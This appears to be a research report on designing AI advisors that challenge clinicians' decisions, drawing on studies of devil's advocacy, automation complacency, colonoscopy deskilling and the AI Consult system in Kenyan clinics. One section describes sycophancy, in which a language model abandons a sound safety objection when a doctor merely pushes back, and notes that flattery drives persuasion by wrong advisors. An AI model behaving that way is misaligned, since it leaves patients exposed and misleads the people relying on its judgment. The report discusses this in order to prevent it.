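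In the metformin case, the advisor should state the specific fact that the doctor may have missed, because withholding it to make the doctor think could put the patient at risk. A question makes more sense when the doctor probably knows something that isn't in the record.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Psychologists were studying how to object to a group's plan long before AI could raise objections. A *devil's advocate* is someone whose task is to argue against a proposal, a role the Catholic Church created in 1587 to test candidates for sainthood. In *dialectical inquiry*, the critic also proposes a rival plan.

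Charles Schwenk combined experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also report that both techniques had improved group performance compared with expert-based approaches without conflict. That comparison is relevant to AI because a system that only recommends a plan works much like an unopposed expert.

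Charlan Nemeth and colleagues asked whether a devil's advocate works as well as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a first-person account of the research, describes two experiments. In the first, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. Everyone favoured a low award. The computer showed each participant prewritten arguments that seemed to come from the other three.

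In some groups, one of these supposed members argued for a high award. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original position.

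Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it helps to know what a devil's advocate really believes. An accomplice typed the same arguments in every group, either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate's real view was unknown in one version, opposed to the arguments in another and the same as the arguments in a third. Participants then proposed solutions to a management problem. The sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates, including the one known to believe the arguments.

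These results don't contradict Schwenk's, because a devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and still be worse than a sincere dissenter. Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether people reached the right decision, so they can't show how many errors each kind of dissent would correct.

The explanation in Spirituality & Health is that people respond differently to someone who is playing a role. A dissenter who persists in an unpopular view makes others consider that they may be wrong. A role-player shows no such conviction, and there is no point in trying to change their mind. Nemeth makes the same point in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but did not test it separately.

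### Whether an AI advisor is in the assigned role

An advisor instructed to oppose every decision is a devil's advocate, so the fact that it objects is no evidence of an error. If 5% of prescriptions are wrong, the chance of an error is still 5% after it objects. A challenge from the first invented advisor in this report raised that chance to 30%. A doctor would be right to ignore the fact that the devil's advocate objected, but can still learn from its arguments.

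An advisor that objects only when it estimates that a decision is wrong is closer to a sincere dissenter. Its objections are informative because it would not have raised them if the evidence had been different. But a designer has still given it the job of finding fault. In Nemeth's second experiment, being asked to object was enough to remove the benefit of dissent, even when everyone knew that the objector agreed with the arguments. A designer could test whether people treat software the same way by showing two groups the same objections, telling one group that the advisor opposes every decision and the other that it objects only when it finds a probable error. Both descriptions would need to look true in practice, or the designer would have to correct the false one afterwards.

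AI can also pass on sincere dissent from people. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles language models play in decisions, describes a system that plays devil's advocate by rewording and presenting group members' messages, so that less popular views are heard. The review lists only two papers in which a model generates or supports minority opinions, compared with eleven in which it combines opinions or helps a group reach consensus.

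### Objecting to a person or to another AI

In experiments, AI objections have opposed either the person's own decision or a recommendation from an AI. Evidence that people will question an AI's recommendation when prompted is only weak evidence that they will question their own decisions.

In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested an AI that objected to the person's own answer. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's help and then gave a final one. A "recommender" named the category it thought most likely, an "analyzer" showed evidence for and against each category, and a "devil's advocate" showed evidence against the participant's choice and marked another category to consider. The evidence was highlighted words, not written arguments. The AI was right on either 90%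 or 65% of the items.

When the AI was more accurate, the recommender led to the most accurate final answers. When it was less accurate, the analyzer led to the most accurate answers, but its lead was statistically significant only over the devil's advocate. The devil's advocate made people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject right advice. Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate at either level of accuracy.

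This devil's advocate objected every time, even when the AI agreed with the participant. People got about 80% of the items right unaided, so roughly four out of five objections were unwarranted. The experiment is therefore good evidence against constant objection, but it provides little evidence about an advisor that objects selectively. It was also small, with just over 20 people in each condition.

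In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a prediction from a specially trained AI model. In most groups, GPT-3.5 also took part as a devil's advocate, with a red skull as its picture. It opposed either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority. Against either target, it made three short criticisms at the start or joined the discussion and replied to people's arguments.

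Of these four designs, only the one that opposed the AI and joined the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate (by 0.135 standard deviations, *p* = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because when researchers test four designs at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one will pass by luck can be almost one in five. The improvement also came mainly from ordinary cases and was not reliable for Black defendants with fewer previous crimes, the group where people most needed to doubt the AI because it was least accurate.

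Having the model oppose the majority had no clear effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that its arguments weren't convincing enough or that its criticism reduced people's confidence. The model also annoyed some participants by repeating itself, and one group decided to "let the devil dance by its own". The groups with the most accurate design rated their own performance lowest, so those ratings would have been a poor guide for choosing a design.

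GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, set up to object only when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. In all, 138 groups of three each chose one of three candidates for a faculty job. Each person knew some facts that the others didn't, and the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing them.

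After each new message, the model scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: summarizing the discussion, encouraging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate by suggesting another candidate. It sent the highest-scoring response if the score was above 70. The model did not know which candidate was best. With the model, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

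These objections opposed the group's own emerging choice, an approach that had not worked in 2024. The difference may come from the newer model, the better timing or the summaries, which nearly all participants received, and the experiment can't separate their effects from that of the objections. The task may matter too. Members of Chiang's groups all saw the same profile of each defendant, while members of Córdova's groups had facts they hadn't yet shared with each other. An objection from a model that doesn't know the answer is more likely to help when it prompts people to share information they already have.

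### When people trust the advisor too much

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested an AI that argued against its own recommendations. In a series of 30 problems, laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI and controlled its accuracy.

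Trust strongly affected how people used the advice. When the AI was wrong and doctors disagreed with it, they still accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. The researchers therefore added a *counter-explanation* when trust rose above a score of 8, giving one or two reasons why the AI's recommendation might be wrong without withdrawing it. For example, the AI might recommend a diagnosis of bronchitis and then mention another possible cause of the symptoms.

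When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% and improved final decisions by 8% to 20% in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. They helped less when the AI showed them every time. When the AI was overconfident, showing them every time made high-trust decisions worse than never showing them.

A forced ten-second pause also made people accept wrong answers to science questions less often, so part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. The method is hard to use in practice because participants had to report their trust after every problem. The researchers tried to infer trust from people's behaviour but couldn't do it accurately enough.

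An advisor that challenges decisions could use the same idea. If a doctor has accepted many challenges in a row, the next challenge could include the best reason for keeping the doctor's original decision.

### Showing enough to expose a bad objection

*The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment in lending, supports giving people the advisor's reasons, although in this case people were objecting to an algorithm. The researchers varied whether loan officers could see the main factors behind each AI recommendation. One of the researchers, Tian Lu, explains the study in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, though the university's introduction says instead that the officers did better when they were encouraged to evaluate the recommendations critically.

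Seeing these factors did not make officers disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it helped them choose better when to disagree. They were more likely to overrule it when its reasons seemed inconsistent, and those decisions were more likely to be improvements. Together, the officers and the algorithm rejected fewer good borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals, though disagreeing too often made decisions worse.

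The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases. The same approach should help with an AI's objections. If the advisor shows that it objects to metformin because of an eGFR of 24, a doctor who knows that the result belongs to another patient can dismiss the objection at once.

### Fluent objections can talk people out of right decisions

A language model can argue well for a wrong answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 difficult two-option questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Some participants had a model that always began by arguing for the right answer, and others had one that was always wrong.

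When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, which doctors often lack, the unreliable model persuaded participants 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, a gap the researchers treat as no real difference.

Conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. Being right gave advisors an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. Language models also persuaded people more often than human advisors (83% of the time compared with 65% in the fourth experiment).

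These figures probably overstate the danger for experts. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge with which to defend a right answer. But an expert with an unusual case may be in a similar position.

Persuasiveness is therefore a poor goal for an advisor. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, and the advisor makes 40 warranted challenges and 95 unwarranted ones. Suppose a fluent version persuades doctors 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, and a doctor who abandons a right prescription replaces it with a wrong one. This version corrects 32 errors but causes 76, so the number of wrong prescriptions rises from 50 to 94. If a plainer version persuades doctors in half of the warranted cases and a tenth of the unwarranted ones, the number falls to about 40.

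The designer should try to widen the gap between those two rates, for example by removing anything that would work equally well in a wrong objection. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, so an objection should not open by praising the doctor's careful thinking.

Giving arguments for both sides may also help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), some participants saw a language model's guess together with its arguments for both possible answers. When the guess was wrong, they were more accurate than participants who didn't see the arguments. However, the study found no evidence that the arguments improved accuracy overall, which suggests that they may also weaken good advice. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes a planned comparison in which clinicians either receive one AI diagnosis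 or judge between two competing ones, each with a justification.

### Sound objections can disappear when people push back

The opposite danger is that a model drops a good objection because the user disagrees. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. If a doctor replies "I've prescribed this for twenty years" and the model apologizes and agrees, the doctor may end up more confident in a dangerous prescription than if the model had never objected.

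The experiments above provide little evidence on how often a model gives up a sound objection. Jones and colleagues note that advisors struggled to defend some false answers coherently, but that doesn't establish the rate.

The advisor should withdraw an objection when it receives relevant new information, but not merely because someone disagrees. Devil's advocates fail partly because nobody can change their minds, and a doctor who knows something that isn't in the record should be able to get the advisor to drop its objection.

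A designer can make this easier by having the advisor state in advance what would resolve its objection. A separate check can then compare the user's reply with that statement. If the doctor reports a new eGFR of 55, the advisor withdraws the objection. If the doctor only repeats the decision, they can still go ahead, but the advisor records the objection as unresolved and doesn't claim to agree.

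Before launch, the designer can test when the advisor withdraws an objection by scripting replies to both warranted and unwarranted challenges. One reply could simply disagree, another could mention the doctor's experience, and a third could give a fact that answers the objection. A good advisor would almost always withdraw after the third reply and almost never after the first two. The test should also include false claims, because the advisor can't always verify what a user tells it. When it can't, it should say that its withdrawal depends on the information being correct.

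### A template for an objection

The evidence supports a short message with four parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | Metformin may be unsafe for this patient. |
| The evidence | The last eGFR was 24, on 3 March. Guidelines advise against metformin below 30. |
| The confidence | Probably right. Reviewers have agreed with about four in five challenges of this kind. |
| What would settle it | A repeat blood test. The patient was dehydrated in March, and the kidneys may have recovered. |

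The claim identifies the possible mistake, which simply recommending another drug would not do. The evidence includes a date and a result that the doctor can check, since the lending experiment suggests that people overrule an algorithm more wisely when they can see its reasons. The confidence level should be based on the advisor's record on similar challenges, not on how confident its wording is. A rough level is probably enough, because three levels worked as well as exact scores in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The last part gives the doctor an option besides obeying or refusing, and gives the advisor a fair reason to withdraw the challenge.

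The message also has to be short enough to read during a consultation. Chiang and colleagues limited each opening criticism to fewer than 20 words. A designer could show the claim and evidence first and let the doctor open the rest, but some doctors would then never see the confidence level or the suggested test.

No experiment has tested this template as a whole. In a simple test, researchers could give doctors invented cases in which half of the challenges are warranted, and randomly assign each doctor to see a bare flag, the template, or a fluent paragraph that argues the same point. The best version would be the one with the most errors corrected, minus the right decisions overturned. Researchers could then remove one part of the template at a time to see which parts are worth keeping.

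## Keeping people's own judgment in use

The advisor will not object to most decisions, and for those the patient depends on how carefully the doctor worked. Doctors who expect frequent corrections may start to enter rough drafts and wait for the advisor to fix them. If the advisor objects rarely and is nearly always right, doctors may read its silence as approval. But if it explains its objections, they may learn from them and make fewer mistakes.

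The evidence on how often an advisor should object is indirect, because none of the experiments below varied the frequency of objections while holding accuracy constant and then measured how well people judged alone. Laboratory tests of how people watch for faults that an automated monitor misses come close to testing whether people trust an advisor's silence. Training studies test whether people keep what an aid has taught them, but those aids guided people instead of objecting. The evidence is thinnest on whether people write rougher drafts because they expect the AI to catch mistakes. Participants in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues put in less effort when the AI was certain, but they saw its score before deciding. In Kenya, clinicians' first drafts triggered fewer red alerts from AI Consult over time, though one would expect more if they were leaving the work to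 the software.

### Watching a monitor that seldom fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* found that people caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions an automated routine missed when the routine's reliability was constant than when it varied. The 40 participants each completed four 30-minute sessions of simulated flight on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while the routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

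Since one of the constant levels was low, a steady record may be enough to make people stop checking, even if it isn't a good one. Other experiments find that the level of reliability also matters. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when nothing explains their behaviour. In one experiment it cites, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still did worse than people working by hand, so deliberately making an advisor less reliable is a poor way to prevent complacency.

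These experiments also don't separate reliability from how often the system intervenes. A monitor that catches more faults intervenes more often, whereas making an advisor intervene less often usually makes it miss more. Trusting an advisor because it rarely intervenes differs from trusting a routine that handles nearly everything.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects with no visible sign. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. With so few cases the pattern is only suggestive, but if it holds, a reminder of the software's limits lasts for about one task. An objection from the advisor may be an even weaker reminder, because it draws attention to the doctor's mistakes rather than the advisor's.

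People are also poor judges of their own lapses. Participants in that study often felt highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's results did not correct this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias in experts or novices. Designers therefore have to change the work itself, because warning people about the problem is not enough.

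### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence from practice comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

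Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the equipment automatically switched the AI on or off according to the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those without it in the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

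Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the additional adenomas missed were probably the less dangerous kind.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this extra work could explain the result. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether doctors hurried. The reason for the examination was unknown for more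 than a third of patients. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, which would be expected if those starting rates were partly due to luck. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists the season as another possible cause.

In randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. If nothing else had changed, examinations with AI should have found adenomas in about 36% of patients, but they found them in 25.3%. That is below the rate before AI was introduced, though the drop from that earlier rate could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. So could a decline in the doctors' technique, since the software can only mark what the camera shows. A comparison group of similar clinics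 that had not adopted AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

The journal later printed several replies. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to parts of the job that the software doesn't do, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They see no harm in this unless a hospital lets doctors lose the skills they need when the AI fails. In an answer printed with the letter, the Polish team called its study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

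A Norwegian trial has since found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

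| | Without AI, before its arrival | With AI | Without AI, on alternate dates | Without AI, after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The confidence intervals include a modest loss but exclude one as large as the Polish study reported, at least for polyps of this size. Ordinary learning could have hidden a loss among the less experienced doctors, because their last phase came about 17 months after their first.

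The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI during weeks when they were also using it, while the Norwegians worked without it after it was withdrawn. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be temporary. A temporary harm would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill, since people can recover attention much faster. If so, an advisor that sometimes goes offline would be particularly dangerous, because each outage would come while people were still used to having it.

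*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a three-year study at a single centre, is also fairly reassuring. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations. Doctors who already found many adenomas kept improving on examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. The study was not randomized, and doctors may improve over three years for many reasons.

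### When an aid teaches

Some aids leave people better at working alone. In the chess experiment that Poulidis and colleagues describe, players who saw only a flag at critical moments later played better than players who saw the best move. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better in independent work than those who trained conventionally, but the study had only six doctors. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised robot-assisted stitching of a kidney wound, some with an expert's path shown on the screen. Those who had seen the path stayed ahead of the others in three sessions without it.

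The less experienced Norwegians, by contrast, found more polyps with AI but showed no clear lasting gain once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The stitching display showed the skill itself, whereas a box around a polyp shows where it is but not how a good doctor would have searched for it. If this difference explains the results, an objection is more likely to teach doctors when it gives a rule they can reuse, such as the eGFR below which metformin is unsafe, than when it only names a better drug.

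A fall in the number of challenges could also mean that doctors have learned to avoid the mistake, which is the best reason for the number to fall. But doctors may then check less because they are rarely challenged, so teaching does not remove the need for the measures below.

### Making people think before they see advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing software so that people have to think before they take advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues studied three forms, in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it.

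An advisor that only objects already requires the person to decide first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends recording the person's decision before the AI's answer appears, which also makes the decision auditable. To discourage hasty decisions, designers could ask people for their main reason as well, though busy people may answer carelessly.

Checking decisions only when people ask preserves more of their independence, because they can finish the case alone first. But an advisor meant to catch unnoticed mistakes will miss some this way, since a doctor who feels sure of a wrong dose won't ask. Checks on request therefore suit second thoughts about a diagnosis better than dangerous prescriptions, which the advisor should check whether or not the doctor asks.

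It is easier to get people to resist bad advice than to get them to do so while still accepting good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The other groups saw it with a disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer left implicit so that they had to work it out.

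The changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected more good advice. Only the disclaimer improved it, and only on the logic questions. Leaving the answer implicit helped people keep their own good answers on both tasks, but they took significantly longer. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice. All the groups answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment shows what these measures add to deciding first, not whether deciding first works.

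The same trade-off applies to objections. In the invented example with 40 warranted challenges and 95 unwarranted ones, suppose doctors act on half of the warranted challenges and a tenth of the unwarranted ones. A warning to be sceptical of the advisor might lower those rates to 40% and 5%. Doctors would then keep about five more correct prescriptions but leave four more wrong ones uncorrected, so the net effect would be small. If the warranted challenges concerned more serious harm, the warning would make things worse.

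One response is to vary the help from case to case. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a press release from Harvard, describes a program by Buçinca and colleagues that chooses between showing a full recommendation, giving a partial explanation and withholding the answer. It bases the choice on the person's skill, the AI's confidence, and a questionnaire measuring how much the person enjoys thinking hard. The researchers can train it to maximize either immediate accuracy or learning over time. In experiments where 316 and 964 people chose exercise for fictitious patients, the version trained for accuracy led to significantly better decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. The release gives no figures for how much people learned. A designer would have to choose between the two aims, because withholding an answer may lead to a worse decision for the current patient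 but help the person make a better one for a later patient.

Users may dislike these measures. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that do less to curb over-reliance. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting uncertain words lowered participants' opinion of the advice, and the groups that did best with Chiang and colleagues' devil's advocate rated their own performance lowest. Yet many people want to keep their skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing theirs through over-reliance on AI. A designer who picks the version with the best satisfaction scores may therefore weaken skills that users value. It would be more useful to tell users why the extra step exists and to require it only where a mistake would be serious.

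### Sending disagreements to a second person

A challenge asks people to judge an objection to their own decision, which they often do badly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, test an arrangement that doesn't require it, called the *hybrid confirmation tree*:

1. A person and an AI each decide, without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without the AI's influence.

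The researchers compared this with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, which contain over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks had two options and included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. For each case, the researchers worked out what the tree would have decided with every possible pair of people. The tree was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI explained its advice, the tree was still clearly better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They did barely better than guessing, so their judgments were useless for settling disagreements.

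The reason for the improvement lies in the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Right final answer with AI advice | Right final answer with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right and the person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong and the person right | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. The second person had no first answer to defend. But people often got the same cases wrong as the AI, so the tree was much worse than advice at rejecting the AI's mistakes. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It would do more harm than advice in a group of patients for whom the AI is usually wrong.

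Berger and colleagues also give a formula for the tree's accuracy when errors are independent. If people are right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *m*, it is

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right at the start, where only the first person is, and where only the AI is. In the last two cases, the second person must also be right for the tree to give the right answer. With people who are right 90% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the tree gives the right answer 95.4% of the time. If the same people received advice and responded at the average rates in the table, they would be right 89.1% of the time, slightly less often than when working alone.

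This method takes up a second person's time. Across the ten datasets, disagreements arose in 22% to 49% of cases, so 1,000 decisions would require 220 to 490 extra judgments. An advisor that objects selectively would need far fewer. The invented advisor that challenges 135 of every 1,000 prescriptions would send those 135 to a second doctor. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as the second judges, because senior staff are scarce and would see only the disputed cases. The weakest third of decision-makers gained most from the tree, which improved on advice by 8 percentage points for them and 1.9 points for the strongest third.

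These results come from recombining old answers from people who judged alone, with no AI or colleague to catch their mistakes. A working clinic might do worse, because a doctor in a real tree would know that disagreements go to someone else and might take less care. If the AI then makes the same mistake as the doctor, the two agree and nobody reviews the case. The first doctor should also learn how each disagreement was resolved, because the tree protects independent judgment but doesn't otherwise give the doctor a chance to improve it.

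### Practice without the advisor

People can keep a skill by using it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that staff regularly do their task without AI, or rotate between doing it with and without assistance. Van de Sande and colleagues propose "AI-off practice", in routine work or simulation, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without AI. Neither proposal specifies how much practice is enough. Practice may also preserve people's ability to check the AI's advice without making them check it, given the evidence that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency.

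Withholding AI so that doctors can practise without it is ethically difficult because patients may lose a benefit. The researchers in Poland considered it acceptable to switch AI on and off by date because colonoscopies with and without AI were both routine care. Whether patients lost anything depends on how much the AI helps. The researchers note that several randomized trials found a benefit, while many observational studies found none.

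The Norwegian figures suggest that the answer depends on the doctor. AI did not help the experienced group, so their patients would lose little on a day without it. The less experienced group found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI, compared with 31.9% before AI was introduced. Less experienced doctors most need practice without AI, but their patients would also lose the most from it. Trainees could practise on recorded cases, or examine patients without AI while a senior colleague watches.

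If an advisor catches overdoses, having doctors practice without it on real patients is hard to justify unless someone else checks the prescriptions. A compromise is for the advisor to wait until the doctor has finished the whole case, then raise any objections before the patient receives anything. This protects the patient, but it is poor practice for working alone because the doctor knows a check is coming. Simulated cases avoid that problem. They also let the hospital include errors that the advisor is known to miss, which the doctor most needs to be able to find.

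### Leaving some decisions unchecked

If an advisor deliberately skips some decisions and people don't know which ones, its silence becomes weaker evidence that a decision is right. In the invented example, about 1.2% of the prescriptions that draw no objection are wrong. If the advisor skips a random fifth of all prescriptions, it makes 32 warranted challenges instead of 40, and the error rate among prescriptions without an objection rises to about 2%.

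That is a small change in the odds, but if doctors act on half of the warranted challenges, it raises the errors that reach patients from 30 to 34 per 1,000 prescriptions. To offset this, doctors would have to become careful enough to write 44 wrong prescriptions per 1,000 instead of 50. The experiment with varying reliability gives some reason to hope that they would become more careful, but its participants faced ten-minute stretches of good and bad performance, and random gaps may not work the same way.

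A hospital that leaves some decisions unchecked should tell its staff that gaps exist, even if it doesn't tell them where. It should never skip the checks for lethal errors. It also shouldn't run a check and hide the result. If the advisor has recorded that a child's dose is too high, withholding that warning to keep the doctor vigilant would be indefensible. The hospital should skip checks only where a mistake does little harm or a later check will catch it.

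Planted errors serve some of the same purpose without exposing patients to the gaps. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into an AI agent's work to see whether the person in charge notices, and responding to misses with a break, a change of task or retraining. An advisor that normally objects to mistakes could do this by raising no objection to a wrong prescription for an invented patient. The system must prevent the order from reaching a pharmacy, and reviewing it takes time that could have gone to a real patient.

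Planted errors are also a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results to measure individual performance. Staff would then have reason to learn what the planted cases look like and save their attention for those.

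## A full case: the AI Consult system in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult is a language-model advisor that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how one clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but AI Consult flagged his high heart rate and suggested checking his heart. She heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

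Penda redesigned AI Consult several times, and researchers then tested it on thousands of patients. This makes it a good example of how the choices about timing, thresholds and force work in practice.

### From a button to a background check

In the first version, introduced in February 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that officers used it in about 60% of visits. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months of 2024, so it may have reached 60% only later.

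Some officers told Obong'o and colleagues in interviews that they asked for advice mainly in complex or unclear cases, so mistakes in cases they felt sure about could go unchecked.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had requested detailed feedback from the tool. In 62% of these visits, the officer changed nothing in the notes as a result. Yet 99.5% of the ratings that officers gave the tool's responses were positive.

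The reviewers considered 115 of the responses (7.8%) potentially harmful. Officers acted at least partly on 58% of the harmful advice but on only 22% of the beneficial advice. This difference doesn't show that officers preferred bad advice, because the two rates aren't directly comparable. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer can "follow" that kind of advice by doing nothing, while following good advice usually means changing something.

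The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background of every visit. It checks the notes at five stages: the vital signs and main complaint, the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment. Each check produces one of three responses.

| Response | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | A moderate concern | A bell icon, which the officer can open or ignore |
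| Red | A safety-critical concern | A pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

A red response is an interruptive alert but not a hard stop, because the officer can acknowledge it and leave the decision unchanged.

### What Penda learned from testing

Penda first tried running the check only when an officer sent the patient to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda therefore changed the check to run when an officer finishes typing in one part of the record and clicks elsewhere.

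This timing works only if officers write their notes during the visit. Some wrote them afterwards, so a patient could have collected the medicine before AI Consult checked the prescription. Penda coached these officers to write as they went, which was a major change for some of them.

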